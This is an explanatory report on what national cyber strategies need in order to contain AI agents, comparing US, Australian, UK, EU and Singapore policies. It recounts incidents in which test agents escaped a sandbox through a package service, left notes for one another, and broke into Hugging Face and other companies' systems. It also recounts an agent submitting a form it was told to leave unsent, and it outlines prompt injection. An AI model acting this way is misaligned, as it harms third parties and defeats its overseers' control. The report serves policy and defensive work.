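# Containing risky agentic AI tools: what a national cyber strategy would need to include

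## What is an agentic AI tool, and what is a national cyber strategy for?

An agentic AI tool, or AI agent, is an AI model that uses software tools to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write code, handle customers' requests and look for weaknesses in their own networks. A national cyber strategy is a government's plan for protecting the country's computer systems. Agents became a pressing issue for these strategies in July 2026, when agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of the country's Medicare health scheme. Attackers also use agents to target other people's systems deliberately.

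### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Suppose a resident asks an agent to fill in a parking permit renewal form on the city's website, but to stop before sending it so that she can check it. The model processes her request and the text of the web page, then writes the next step, which is to type the car's registration number in the third box. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out that step in a browser and feeds the resulting page back to the model, which writes another step. The loop runs until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness stops it. The browser is one of the agent's tools; others could include a calendar, a payment service or a command line. The agent also needs credentials to open her account, here her password and perhaps a card number, and network access to reach the city's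 site.

Developers often run the tools inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting outside systems. OpenAI uses isolated virtual computers in the cloud to carry out the actions a model generates, such as editing a PowerPoint file, and to restrict what those actions can affect.

Each of these parts can be limited, usually by a different person or organization. The developer, the company that trains the model, influences how readily the model stops at an obstacle. The operator, who runs the agent and sets its task, decides which credentials it holds. A network administrator can block every connection except the one to the city's site, and the city can turn away automated visitors. A rule that addresses only AI developers therefore misses several others who could prevent an accident.

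The resident's request to stop before sending is the weakest limit in the example because to the model it is just more text. Anthropic ran into this problem in an evaluation where its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a web form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. A harness that blocked the submit button would not have depended on how the model interpreted the page.

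### What a strategy does, and what it leaves to others

A national cyber strategy usually states goals, names the bodies responsible for them, promises money and announces laws the government plans to propose. Officials and companies do not have to change what they do until a directive, a contract or a statute requires it.

There can be a long gap between the two. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers AI policy as a whole and is not a cyber strategy, but it works in the same way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's aim of bringing AI into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices". The plan gave this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. NIST held a workshop in May 2026. On 16 October, fifteen months after the plan, it published ten practices with the National Security Agency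 (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns of and helps respond to cyber incidents in the United States. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented them as progress on the plan's recommendation. The practices are voluntary and add no legal obligations for developers.

Directives can move faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes an order President Trump signed in June 2026, which tells federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, the Department of War's systems and civilian government systems. Such an order binds officials, but a government generally needs a contract or a statute to bind a private company. Voluntary guidance can also gain force over time without either. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the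 October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably.

Another order, of 29 September 2026, told US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers the same technologies that "AI" covers in statute. An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing AI.

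A national cyber strategy can settle who is responsible for what before an emergency. An agent's developer may be in one country, the contractor that tests it in another and the organisation it breaks into in a third, so officials in each government need to know which office takes the first call.

### Three risks with different remedies

Much of the public argument about "rogue AI" runs together three situations that have little in common except the technology.

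Criminals or a hostile state may run the agent themselves, using an agentic offensive framework, which is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. The agent is then doing what its operator wants, so asking operators to limit their agents won't help. The remedies are the target's own defences, police work, and the developer's power to close the attacker's account. The developer loses that power if the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it on private machines.

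An outsider may hijack someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that the agent will read. If the resident's agent searches her email for last year's permit number, it might read a stranger's message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The model receives her request and the stranger's words as the same kind of text, and it may act on either. In this case the operator is a victim, and the outsider can use whatever credentials she gave the agent. Operators can reduce the damage by giving an agent only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege, and by requiring a person to approve consequential steps.

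An agent may also exceed its task without anyone telling it to. Deterrence does not help in this case, because there is no hostile person to deter. The remedies fall to the developer and the operator, who can train the model differently, contain the agent and monitor it. OpenAI found that the risk was greater in models that could work for longer. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in the sandbox, but a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

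It is disputed how much of this third risk comes from the models and how much from careless engineering, and the answer affects what a strategy should require. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI, whose agents got around restrictions, from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that industry critics blame many of the episodes on security lapses at the companies. If they are right, ordinary security rules would address most of this risk.

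In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the break-ins by its models as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew part of that assessment. Its researchers had reviewed the transcripts and rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The researchers also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is wary of applying those rates to real systems. Still, all three models faced the same flawed environment, so it is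 hard to attribute such a wide gap to the environment.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. The behaviour in the transcripts looks more like intruding on third parties to finish an assigned task than like a "rogue" agent pursuing its own plans.

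### Control incidents and near-misses

The October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), officially name this third risk a "control incident". It occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

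A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident, which American law has long defined, roughly, as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a system is the target. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves machinery without permission or writes to strangers may cause a control incident without any hacking. An attack that a criminal carries out with an obedient agent is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident.

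The word "implicit" matters in practice. Anthropic's models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of data. The prompts told them to attack, wrongly told them they had no internet access, and did not list which systems were in scope. Under the agencies' wording, an attack on a real company was almost certainly still uninstructed, since no operator of such an exercise means to permit one, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced. The case would have been easier to judge if the prompt had stated the scope, which is now one of the practices expected of operators.

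"Significant" is harder to define. The agencies leave incident severity scores to future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to set its own criteria. So if two developers each saw an agent submit a form it had been told to leave alone, only one of them might record a control incident.

The definition excludes hijacked agents. The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, and an agent that follows a prompt injection is acting on an attacker's instruction. They also exclude models that someone has deliberately backdoored to misbehave on a hidden cue. This makes sense because cases in which an attacker supplied the prompt reveal little about why agents overstep without prompting, and the two problems need different fixes. A hijacked agent that leaks its owner's mail has also caused a cybersecurity incident, so any duties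 that cover such incidents still apply.

The boundary is awkward for a national strategy, though, because when an organisation first finds an agent doing something it should not, nobody may know yet whether planted text caused it. The agent needs stopping either way, and if the choice of procedure depended on the cause, establishing the cause first would delay that.

### How many cases

Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, according to the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half reached an outside party. His own tally, from company reports and other documented instances, is "most likely over 80", but he doesn't list the individual cases behind either number. The lower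 figure is plausible, because the developers have reported at least eleven intrusions as well as milder cases, such as those in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic has reported four break-ins. Google's model entered three companies' systems and Meta's entered one, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. OpenAI's tally includes Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and a website that OpenAI says its model exploited during an outside firm's test. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations by late September, but each notice probably should not count as a case, because OpenAI stresses that a notice does not necessarily mean an intrusion, as SGGP reports in *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*. The much larger count in Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security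 incidents*, includes any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, and most of those are not known to have caused harm, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*.

### Five stages of managing an incident

The agencies sort their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Security teams will recognise most of this. A speaker's abstract in the programme of the May workshop (NIST, 2026) lists the four phases of the older cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The new scheme makes recovery and reporting separate stages.

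To prepare, an organisation limits what its agents can reach, builds the means to cut them off and rehearses its response. The agencies tell it to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". To detect incidents, it monitors the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and tests the monitors because an agent may be able to interfere with them. To respond, staff preserve the evidence, shut down the agent and pause similar ones.

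Recovery is the stage where handling an agent differs most from ordinary practice. The organisation should not restart an agent until it has checked that the containment works, for example by replaying the incident against the new controls. If the incident happened during training, a careless recovery can make matters worse in a way that restoring a hacked server does not, because further training may reinforce the behaviour that caused the trouble or make it harder to detect. The National Law Review lists both effects among those that the agencies want a recovery procedure to avoid.

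Reporting means notifying the affected parties, the government and the public, and it runs alongside the other stages. The agencies wrote this guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The Mitiga executive objects that none of the organisations on his list of victims was training or evaluating an agent when one reached it. Developers have instructions to notify such organisations, but a hospital or statistics office that finds an unknown agent in its systems also has to detect, respond and recover, using its own logs and usually without knowing whose agent it is.

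## What do current national strategies say about AI agents?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the American cyber strategy was four months old, Australia's latest action plan was one month old, and Britain had not yet published its national plan. The American strategy describes agents as a tool for defending and disrupting networks, and the Australian plan doesn't mention them. Neither makes an office responsible for dealing with an agent that has escaped its operator's control.

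A government can treat AI agents as a tool to adopt, a threat to defend against or something to contain. Of the five jurisdictions below, only the UK has clearly done all three, through announcements and a budget because its plan is late.

| Document | How agents appear | Body, deadline or money |
|---|---|---|
| United States: cyber strategy, March 2026 | A tool to adopt | None |
| Australia: Horizon 2 Action Plan, June 2026 | Not mentioned; AI in general is both a threat and a tool | Department of Home Affairs; end of 2028; A$89.3 million for the whole programme |
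| United Kingdom: announcements and budget, October 2026 | A tool, a threat and a thing to contain | £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit; £60 million for defensive agents |
| European Union: AI Act, in force since August 2024 | No category of their own; general duties may apply | The AI Office, the Commission and national bodies; duties phased in from February 2025 |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework, January 2026 | A thing to govern, through voluntary guidance | Infocomm Media Development Authority |

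### Adopt quickly, or fix the basics first

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) mentions agents twice, both times under the fifth of its six policy pillars, which covers critical and emerging technologies. The administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. Disruption here seems to mean interfering with an adversary's networks, so the promise covers attack as well as defence. The administration also promises to use diplomacy to ensure that agentic AI "advances innovation and global stability". The closest the passage comes to containment is saying that adoption should happen "securely".

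Neither promise has an office, a date or a budget attached. The strategy is only a few pages long, and the administration left the details to later documents. The June order on federal defences and an August memorandum on private companies have since supplied some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes all six pillars as mirroring earlier policy, so the lack of new mechanisms for agents is not surprising. The diplomatic promise looks the weaker of the two. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, the State Department bureau that consolidated American cyber diplomacy no longer exists, its ambassador-level post is vacant and CISA has lost international staff offices.

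Australia's government has defined who does what more clearly. Its strategy runs from 2023 to 2030, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) covers the current phase. The government has to deliver 64 initiatives by the end of 2028, according to the department's *Horizon 2* page. Cyber Daily's *Tony Burke announces ‘new program of work’ under Horizon 2* (2026) reports that the minister for cyber security has committed A$89.3 million over four years to the programme.

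Two of the initiatives could apply to a runaway agent. In one, officials will assess whether the country's crisis management arrangements could cope with a major AI incident. In the other, they will improve the government's knowledge of AI incidents in critical infrastructure by sharing more information with regulators and industry through existing forums. The Department of Home Affairs leads both, and each has a list of contributing agencies. The American strategy offers less than this, but an assessment can only identify gaps in the arrangements. The government announced the Medicare case three months into the programme, which is due to finish by the end of 2028.

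The plan also cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations that reported a security incident involving AI lacked proper AI access controls. The figure covers only organisations that reported an incident, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are. It suggests that access is a good place to start, but none of the plan's 64 initiatives deals specifically with access controls for AI.

In its annual threat report of October 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber agency, described "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The June plan was about people using AI to attack, while the October report also covers agents that attack without being told to.

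Australia's advice to its own agencies on adopting AI is close to the opposite of the US government's. A Home Affairs advisory, which agencies must follow, says they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix long-neglected basics such as patching. In companion guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that AI can cut manual work and speed up detection. But it puts AI near the end of a six-step sequence, after agencies have settled their configurations, reduced what attackers can reach and dealt with ageing systems (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

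Both governments' positions have merit. The same Australian advisory warns that advanced AI is cutting the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from days to hours. Human staff may not be able to patch that fast, which is the best argument for defensive agents. But an agent that repairs a network needs extensive access to it, and a badly configured network gives a misbehaving agent more to exploit. Australia's approach of doing the basics first is safer for an agency that is behind on them, but less persuasive for one that has already done them and still can't keep up.

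### Britain's announcements and its missing plan

British ministers planned to publish a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025. They later renamed it the National Cyber Action Plan. In April 2026 the UK Government (2026) promised it for the summer, after consulting more than 500 businesses and organisations. The launch slipped in July amid Keir Starmer's resignation, and again in November. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported a new target of 9 December.

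The Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January, covers only the public sector. It has £210 million in funding and a Government Cyber Unit to coordinate incident response between departments, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. The plan would offer little direct help to a private company that found someone else's AI agent in its systems.

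The measures aimed at agents came on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's national cyber agency, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, are working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The government expects that a major incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it is used to. Ministers will also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime to cover "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight, and will look at how to identify and report near-misses.

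Funding followed in the October budget. Martin lists £40 million to set up a National Agentic Security Unit, which will address threats from agents acting autonomously, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield. Cyber Shield is a planned defence system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure networks. A further £70 million goes to an AI-powered centre at the NCSC for finding vulnerabilities, and the AI Security Institute gets £120 million over four years. Cyber Shield's first phase alone gets more than the new unit, although some of the institute's work is also relevant to control.

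Cyber Shield would itself need to be contained. SecurityWeek describes teams of agents that act as attackers and defenders, work across organisations and repair weaknesses automatically. The NCSC's list of required capabilities includes reliable and explainable AI, as well as national-level scanning and mitigation. An agent that misjudged a repair might take down one company's server. If it had authority to act nationally, it could repeat the mistake in many places before anyone noticed.

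The British approach is the most complete of the five, but much of it is still only a commitment to consider action. The bill that ministers may strengthen took more than four years to reach Parliament, and Martin reports that enforcement is now unlikely before 2028. A House of Lords committee has complained that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks by hostile states.

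In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors. That history is an argument for funding a specialist unit and the institute's hundred or more technical experts before the bill passes. But the 1833 inspectors had a law to enforce, and a unit without legal powers would depend on companies' cooperation.

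### Rules outside the cyber strategies

The European Union's most important text on AI agents is the AI Act, which covers AI in general. It bans some practices and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, arrange human oversight and monitor performance after a product goes on sale. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and that a later regulation changed the schedule for several of the high-risk duties.

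Those duties can apply to agents, but the Act gives more weight to what a system is used for than to what it can access. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that books travel probably would not, even if it had a company's payment card and full access to the company's email. The travel-booking agent may nevertheless be the greater concern for containment. Prabhakar and colleagues note that agents can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policies often don't directly specify who has authority over an agent, who monitors it and who can intervene.

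Singapore addressed agents by name earlier than most countries, issuing a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face break-in. Its budget includes S$1 billion over five years for AI generally. The government relies on voluntary guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework. Companies in the EU may face penalties, but under rules written mostly for other purposes.

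To compare countries fairly, Prabhakar and colleagues assess each country's whole portfolio of official documents, since looking only at the best-known strategy may miss both strengths and gaps. Their criteria include whether the portfolio governs serious AI risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry out their commitments. An assessor scores each point on a fixed scale, ties the score to a particular provision, and records legal force separately from clarity and resources. The comparison covers the EU and seven countries: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

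Considering each country's full set of policies, rather than its strategy alone, changes the assessment of the United States most. The March strategy has almost nothing on containment, but the voluntary October practices are detailed. Australia's review of its crisis arrangements has a responsible department and a date, but it places no duty on anyone who runs an agent. Britain's new unit has funding and a purpose but does not yet have a statute. A single score for each country would hide these differences, so it is better to assess the parts separately.

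The method can only partly show how well a country could handle an emergency, because it measures written policy and not enforcement or results. Its policy information also stops at 15 August 2026, before the British announcements and the American practices, so it leaves out some of the most relevant documents on agents.

### Who should lead, and what should they watch?

A year before the July incidents, *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center (Atir, 2025), warned that no single US agency had clear jurisdiction over agents. The country also had no mandatory security standards specific to agents, no register of where they were running and no consistent system for reporting their failures. Meanwhile, private companies were setting the technical standards for how agents connect to tools and to each other. Atir feared that these standards would become public infrastructure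 before any public body had a say in them.

Atir wants the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to take the lead. The office advises the president and sets priorities across agencies, so it can bring together NIST, CISA, the research funders and the officials who buy software for the government. An agency such as CISA sees the security problem but doesn't control research money or procurement. The case for a central coordinator is strong because the powers to influence AI agents are spread across government.

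OSTP is less suited to emergencies because it coordinates policy and doesn't run a round-the-clock operations centre. It could decide in advance who should act, but it would be a poor choice to run the response. It would make sense for a strategy to name OSTP for the planning and an operational agency for the response. The White House's March 2026 strategy named neither for AI agents.

Within six months, she wanted a national register of agents in critical sectors such as healthcare and finance, a federal programme to test agents for weaknesses, and security requirements for any agent the government funds or buys. Within eighteen months, by December 2026, she wanted risk tiers based on an agent's autonomy, access and potential for harm, a task force under OSTP, and compulsory reporting of security breaches and agent failures. Legislation on liability and a certification mark for highly autonomous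 agents would follow by mid-2028. The October practices on reporting remain voluntary.

The register would not have included the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still being tested and had not been deployed in a hospital or bank. It could still help after an incident, for instance by showing which other hospitals ran the same product. Risk tiers are based on what an agent can access, so they seem more useful for prevention, provided they also apply during testing.

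The number of agents is a further difficulty for any register. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, open with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety each. A misconfigured database then exposed 1.5 million access tokens, along with email addresses and private messages. That kind of mistake is familiar, but Csernatoni and Pawlak see a new problem in how hard it becomes to establish who is responsible for an action when so few people run so many agents. Registering the operators would be far more practical than registering every agent.

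They argue that cyber defence still assumes human adversaries, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in sequence, and that the EU has to adapt within years. They recommend a strategy for real-time monitoring, investment in AI defences and less dependence on American frontier models. Monitoring fits the problem best, since it could help with both an attacker's agent and one that has strayed from its task. But a government that watches networks may see only the traffic an agent produces. The operator or developer holds the agent's instructions and the record of its steps, so a monitoring strategy also needs a way to get them quickly.

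AI defences mainly protect against deliberate attacks, and they need containment themselves, as Cyber Shield does. The argument about dependence concerns access to models. When that argument was made, an American export-control directive had led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers. European defenders who relied on those models would have suddenly lost access. Building European models would reduce that risk, but a European agent could still exceed its task.

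### When the government runs the agents

All of these proposals treat the state as a defender or a regulator. In August 2026 the US government also took a step towards sponsoring attacks that agents could carry out. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme under which private American companies may break into foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf, either secretly to gather intelligence or to disrupt, damage or destroy the systems. The published text mentions "automation" only as a way to streamline the programme's own procedures. It does not mention AI, but nothing in it excludes the use of agents.

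Companies need written approval for every operation they propose. The National Coordination Center, a federal body set up under an executive order of January 2025, runs the programme, and its two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each proposal. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A million dollars would matter much less to a large AI developer than to the small specialist firms that the White House wants to attract.

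A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, minimise what it has collected and notify the center immediately. The examples given are accidentally targeting a US person, a system in the United States or a system that a US person controls, but the wording is broad enough to cover a hospital in a third country if it was outside the approved operation. The duty begins only when the company discovers the problem, and an unattended agent could do a lot before then.

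Written approval raises a similar difficulty. A director can approve a target and a plan for human hackers and expect them to call if the plan has to change. An agent chooses its next step itself, so the approval would have to set limits that the harness can enforce.

Part of the argument for going ahead is that American companies have skills and capacity that the government lacks, and the administration wants to use "every available tool" against transnational crime, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, sees the memorandum as an important signal to adversaries that the United States is hardening its posture, but thinks much depends on how officials implement it and how much risk companies will accept.

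Another argument for using agents is speed. Attackers already use them, including a China-linked group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. A team that needs a week to map a criminal network may find that the criminals have moved, whereas an agent might map it in an hour. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an article by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts that adversaries will not wait to use agents and that the US government is unlikely to wait either, so the disagreement is over the conditions for using them.

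Colleagues of the Just Security author had described three ways in which operators could lose control of a highly capable hacking agent: the agent may pursue its task in ways the operators did not want, an adversary may exploit it, or several agents may fail together. The July incidents happened during tests, and the people affected could recover. An agent ordered to attack real targets could harm bystanders, interfere with other American operations or provoke a military response.

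The definition of a target adds to that danger. The White House tells officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some criminal groups have hard-to-prove links to states. A company could therefore attack a group in good faith and later find out that it was a contractor for a foreign intelligence service.

Just Security proposes eight guardrails for any AI system that companies use in the programme:

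1. Test the system beforehand in realistic and highly secure cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no real damage.
2. Have senior officials certify privately that the system is fit for the work and political leaders certify that its use is appropriate, then notify the relevant committees of Congress of the decision and the reasons, whichever way it goes.
3. Monitor the system in real time, during tests as well as operations.
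4. Build in ways to constrain it, intervene or shut it down, and train its operators to use them.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can tamper with.
6. Limit AI operations to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk of losing control.
7. Increase the penalties for companies that breach their contracts or act negligently or recklessly while using AI.
8. Require stricter reporting of operations that exceed their limits, with the center informing Congress and making as much public as possible.

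Some of these guardrails would slow operations more than others. Monitoring, shutdown controls and logs take work to build, but they then run alongside an operation. They would also make the existing duty to stop and notify more effective, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Certification and a shorter list of targets would cause the most delay, and officials in a hurry are most likely to object to them. The author suggests that the guardrails could change as methods of control improve. That seems reasonable for certification, since a system with a good record in the ranges would need less scrutiny the next time. The limit on targets should probably last longer, because better control of an agent doesn't correct a mistaken judgement about who owns the network it attacks.

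The programme's directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write its operating procedures. They must send the White House a first status report by 8 February 2027, but the memorandum does not require that report to cover whether any company used an agent.

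## How can the people who run an agent limit what it can do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests in 2026 in which they wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach the internet. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier the company had built. Anthropic's test machines had been online all along because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, to measure how well its models could hack. Each run had its own closed container with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that held copies of public packages and had its own internet connection for fetching new ones. OpenAI assumed that agents would use the service only to install software.

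OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had been using the service for unintended purposes since May. During training they left notes there for one another, and later they found ways to reach the internet through it. By 4 July their activity had overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Within about a day of the tests resuming on 7 July, agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

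Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the exercises. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data or its products.

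The difficulty of the exercises made the problem worse. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and exercises from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI had also turned off the protections that its customers' agents run under, to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet, even indirectly. The only exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web content. By 25 July, OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

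Other operators can probably learn most from the failed repair in early July. OpenAI closed the known holes, which is a normal response to a break-in, but this protected it for only about a day. The new design is based on the assumption that agents will eventually take over some machine or service, and is meant to keep them from reaching any others from there.

### Anthropic's test machines

Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. The prompts told the models that the machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic assumed that Irregular had done this, and nobody checked. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of them, which made up three incidents.

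In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. A later review of 481 million transcripts brought the number of cases to four, all in environments built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

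These models had no barrier to get past. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify the setup before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible exercise tend to look for another way to complete it.

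A connection test before each run would have taken almost no effort and caught Anthropic's mistake, but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's containers really had no direct connection.

### What the agencies advise

Official advice on these problems already existed. On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, six agencies from five countries published joint guidance for organisations that build, buy or run agents. CISA and the NSA wrote it with the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

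- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure setup, such as checking an agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or when an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
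- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent, tool or design choice led to an action.

OpenAI's package service was a structural risk, and the open connection on Anthropic's test machines was a configuration risk.

The American practices of October are written for a narrower audience and are more specific about containment. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers technical controls in practice 1 and people in practice 2. Under practice 2, an organisation opens a channel for outsiders' reports and works with independent auditors. It also assesses the risk before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and goes ahead only when its leaders are satisfied, according to National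 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. One assessment can cover several runs, which keeps the burden manageable, but a change in the setup between runs could be missed.

### Access and identity

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, is the most widely useful control because it works whatever the cause of the problem. An agent with no access to payroll data can't leak it, whether a criminal planted an instruction, the model misread its task or a programmer made a mistake. It is hard to know what access a task needs, because people buy agents partly to handle requests that nobody foresaw, so operators are tempted to grant broad access.

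The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fictional organisation that gave a procurement agent access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromised a minor tool connected to the agent could change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs looked normal because a trusted agent had carried out every action. Least privilege would have reduced the damage, but a procurement agent needs some power to approve things, and an attacker can abuse that too.

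The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that expire when its job ends. OpenAI had given many of its test agents one shared credential for the package service. The agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw. When many agents share a credential, staff can't easily tell from the logs which agent did what, and can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

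Separate credentials also help after an incident. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can act through several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off its access to every service that relies on them. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar would also tie each agent's outbound connections to its identity.

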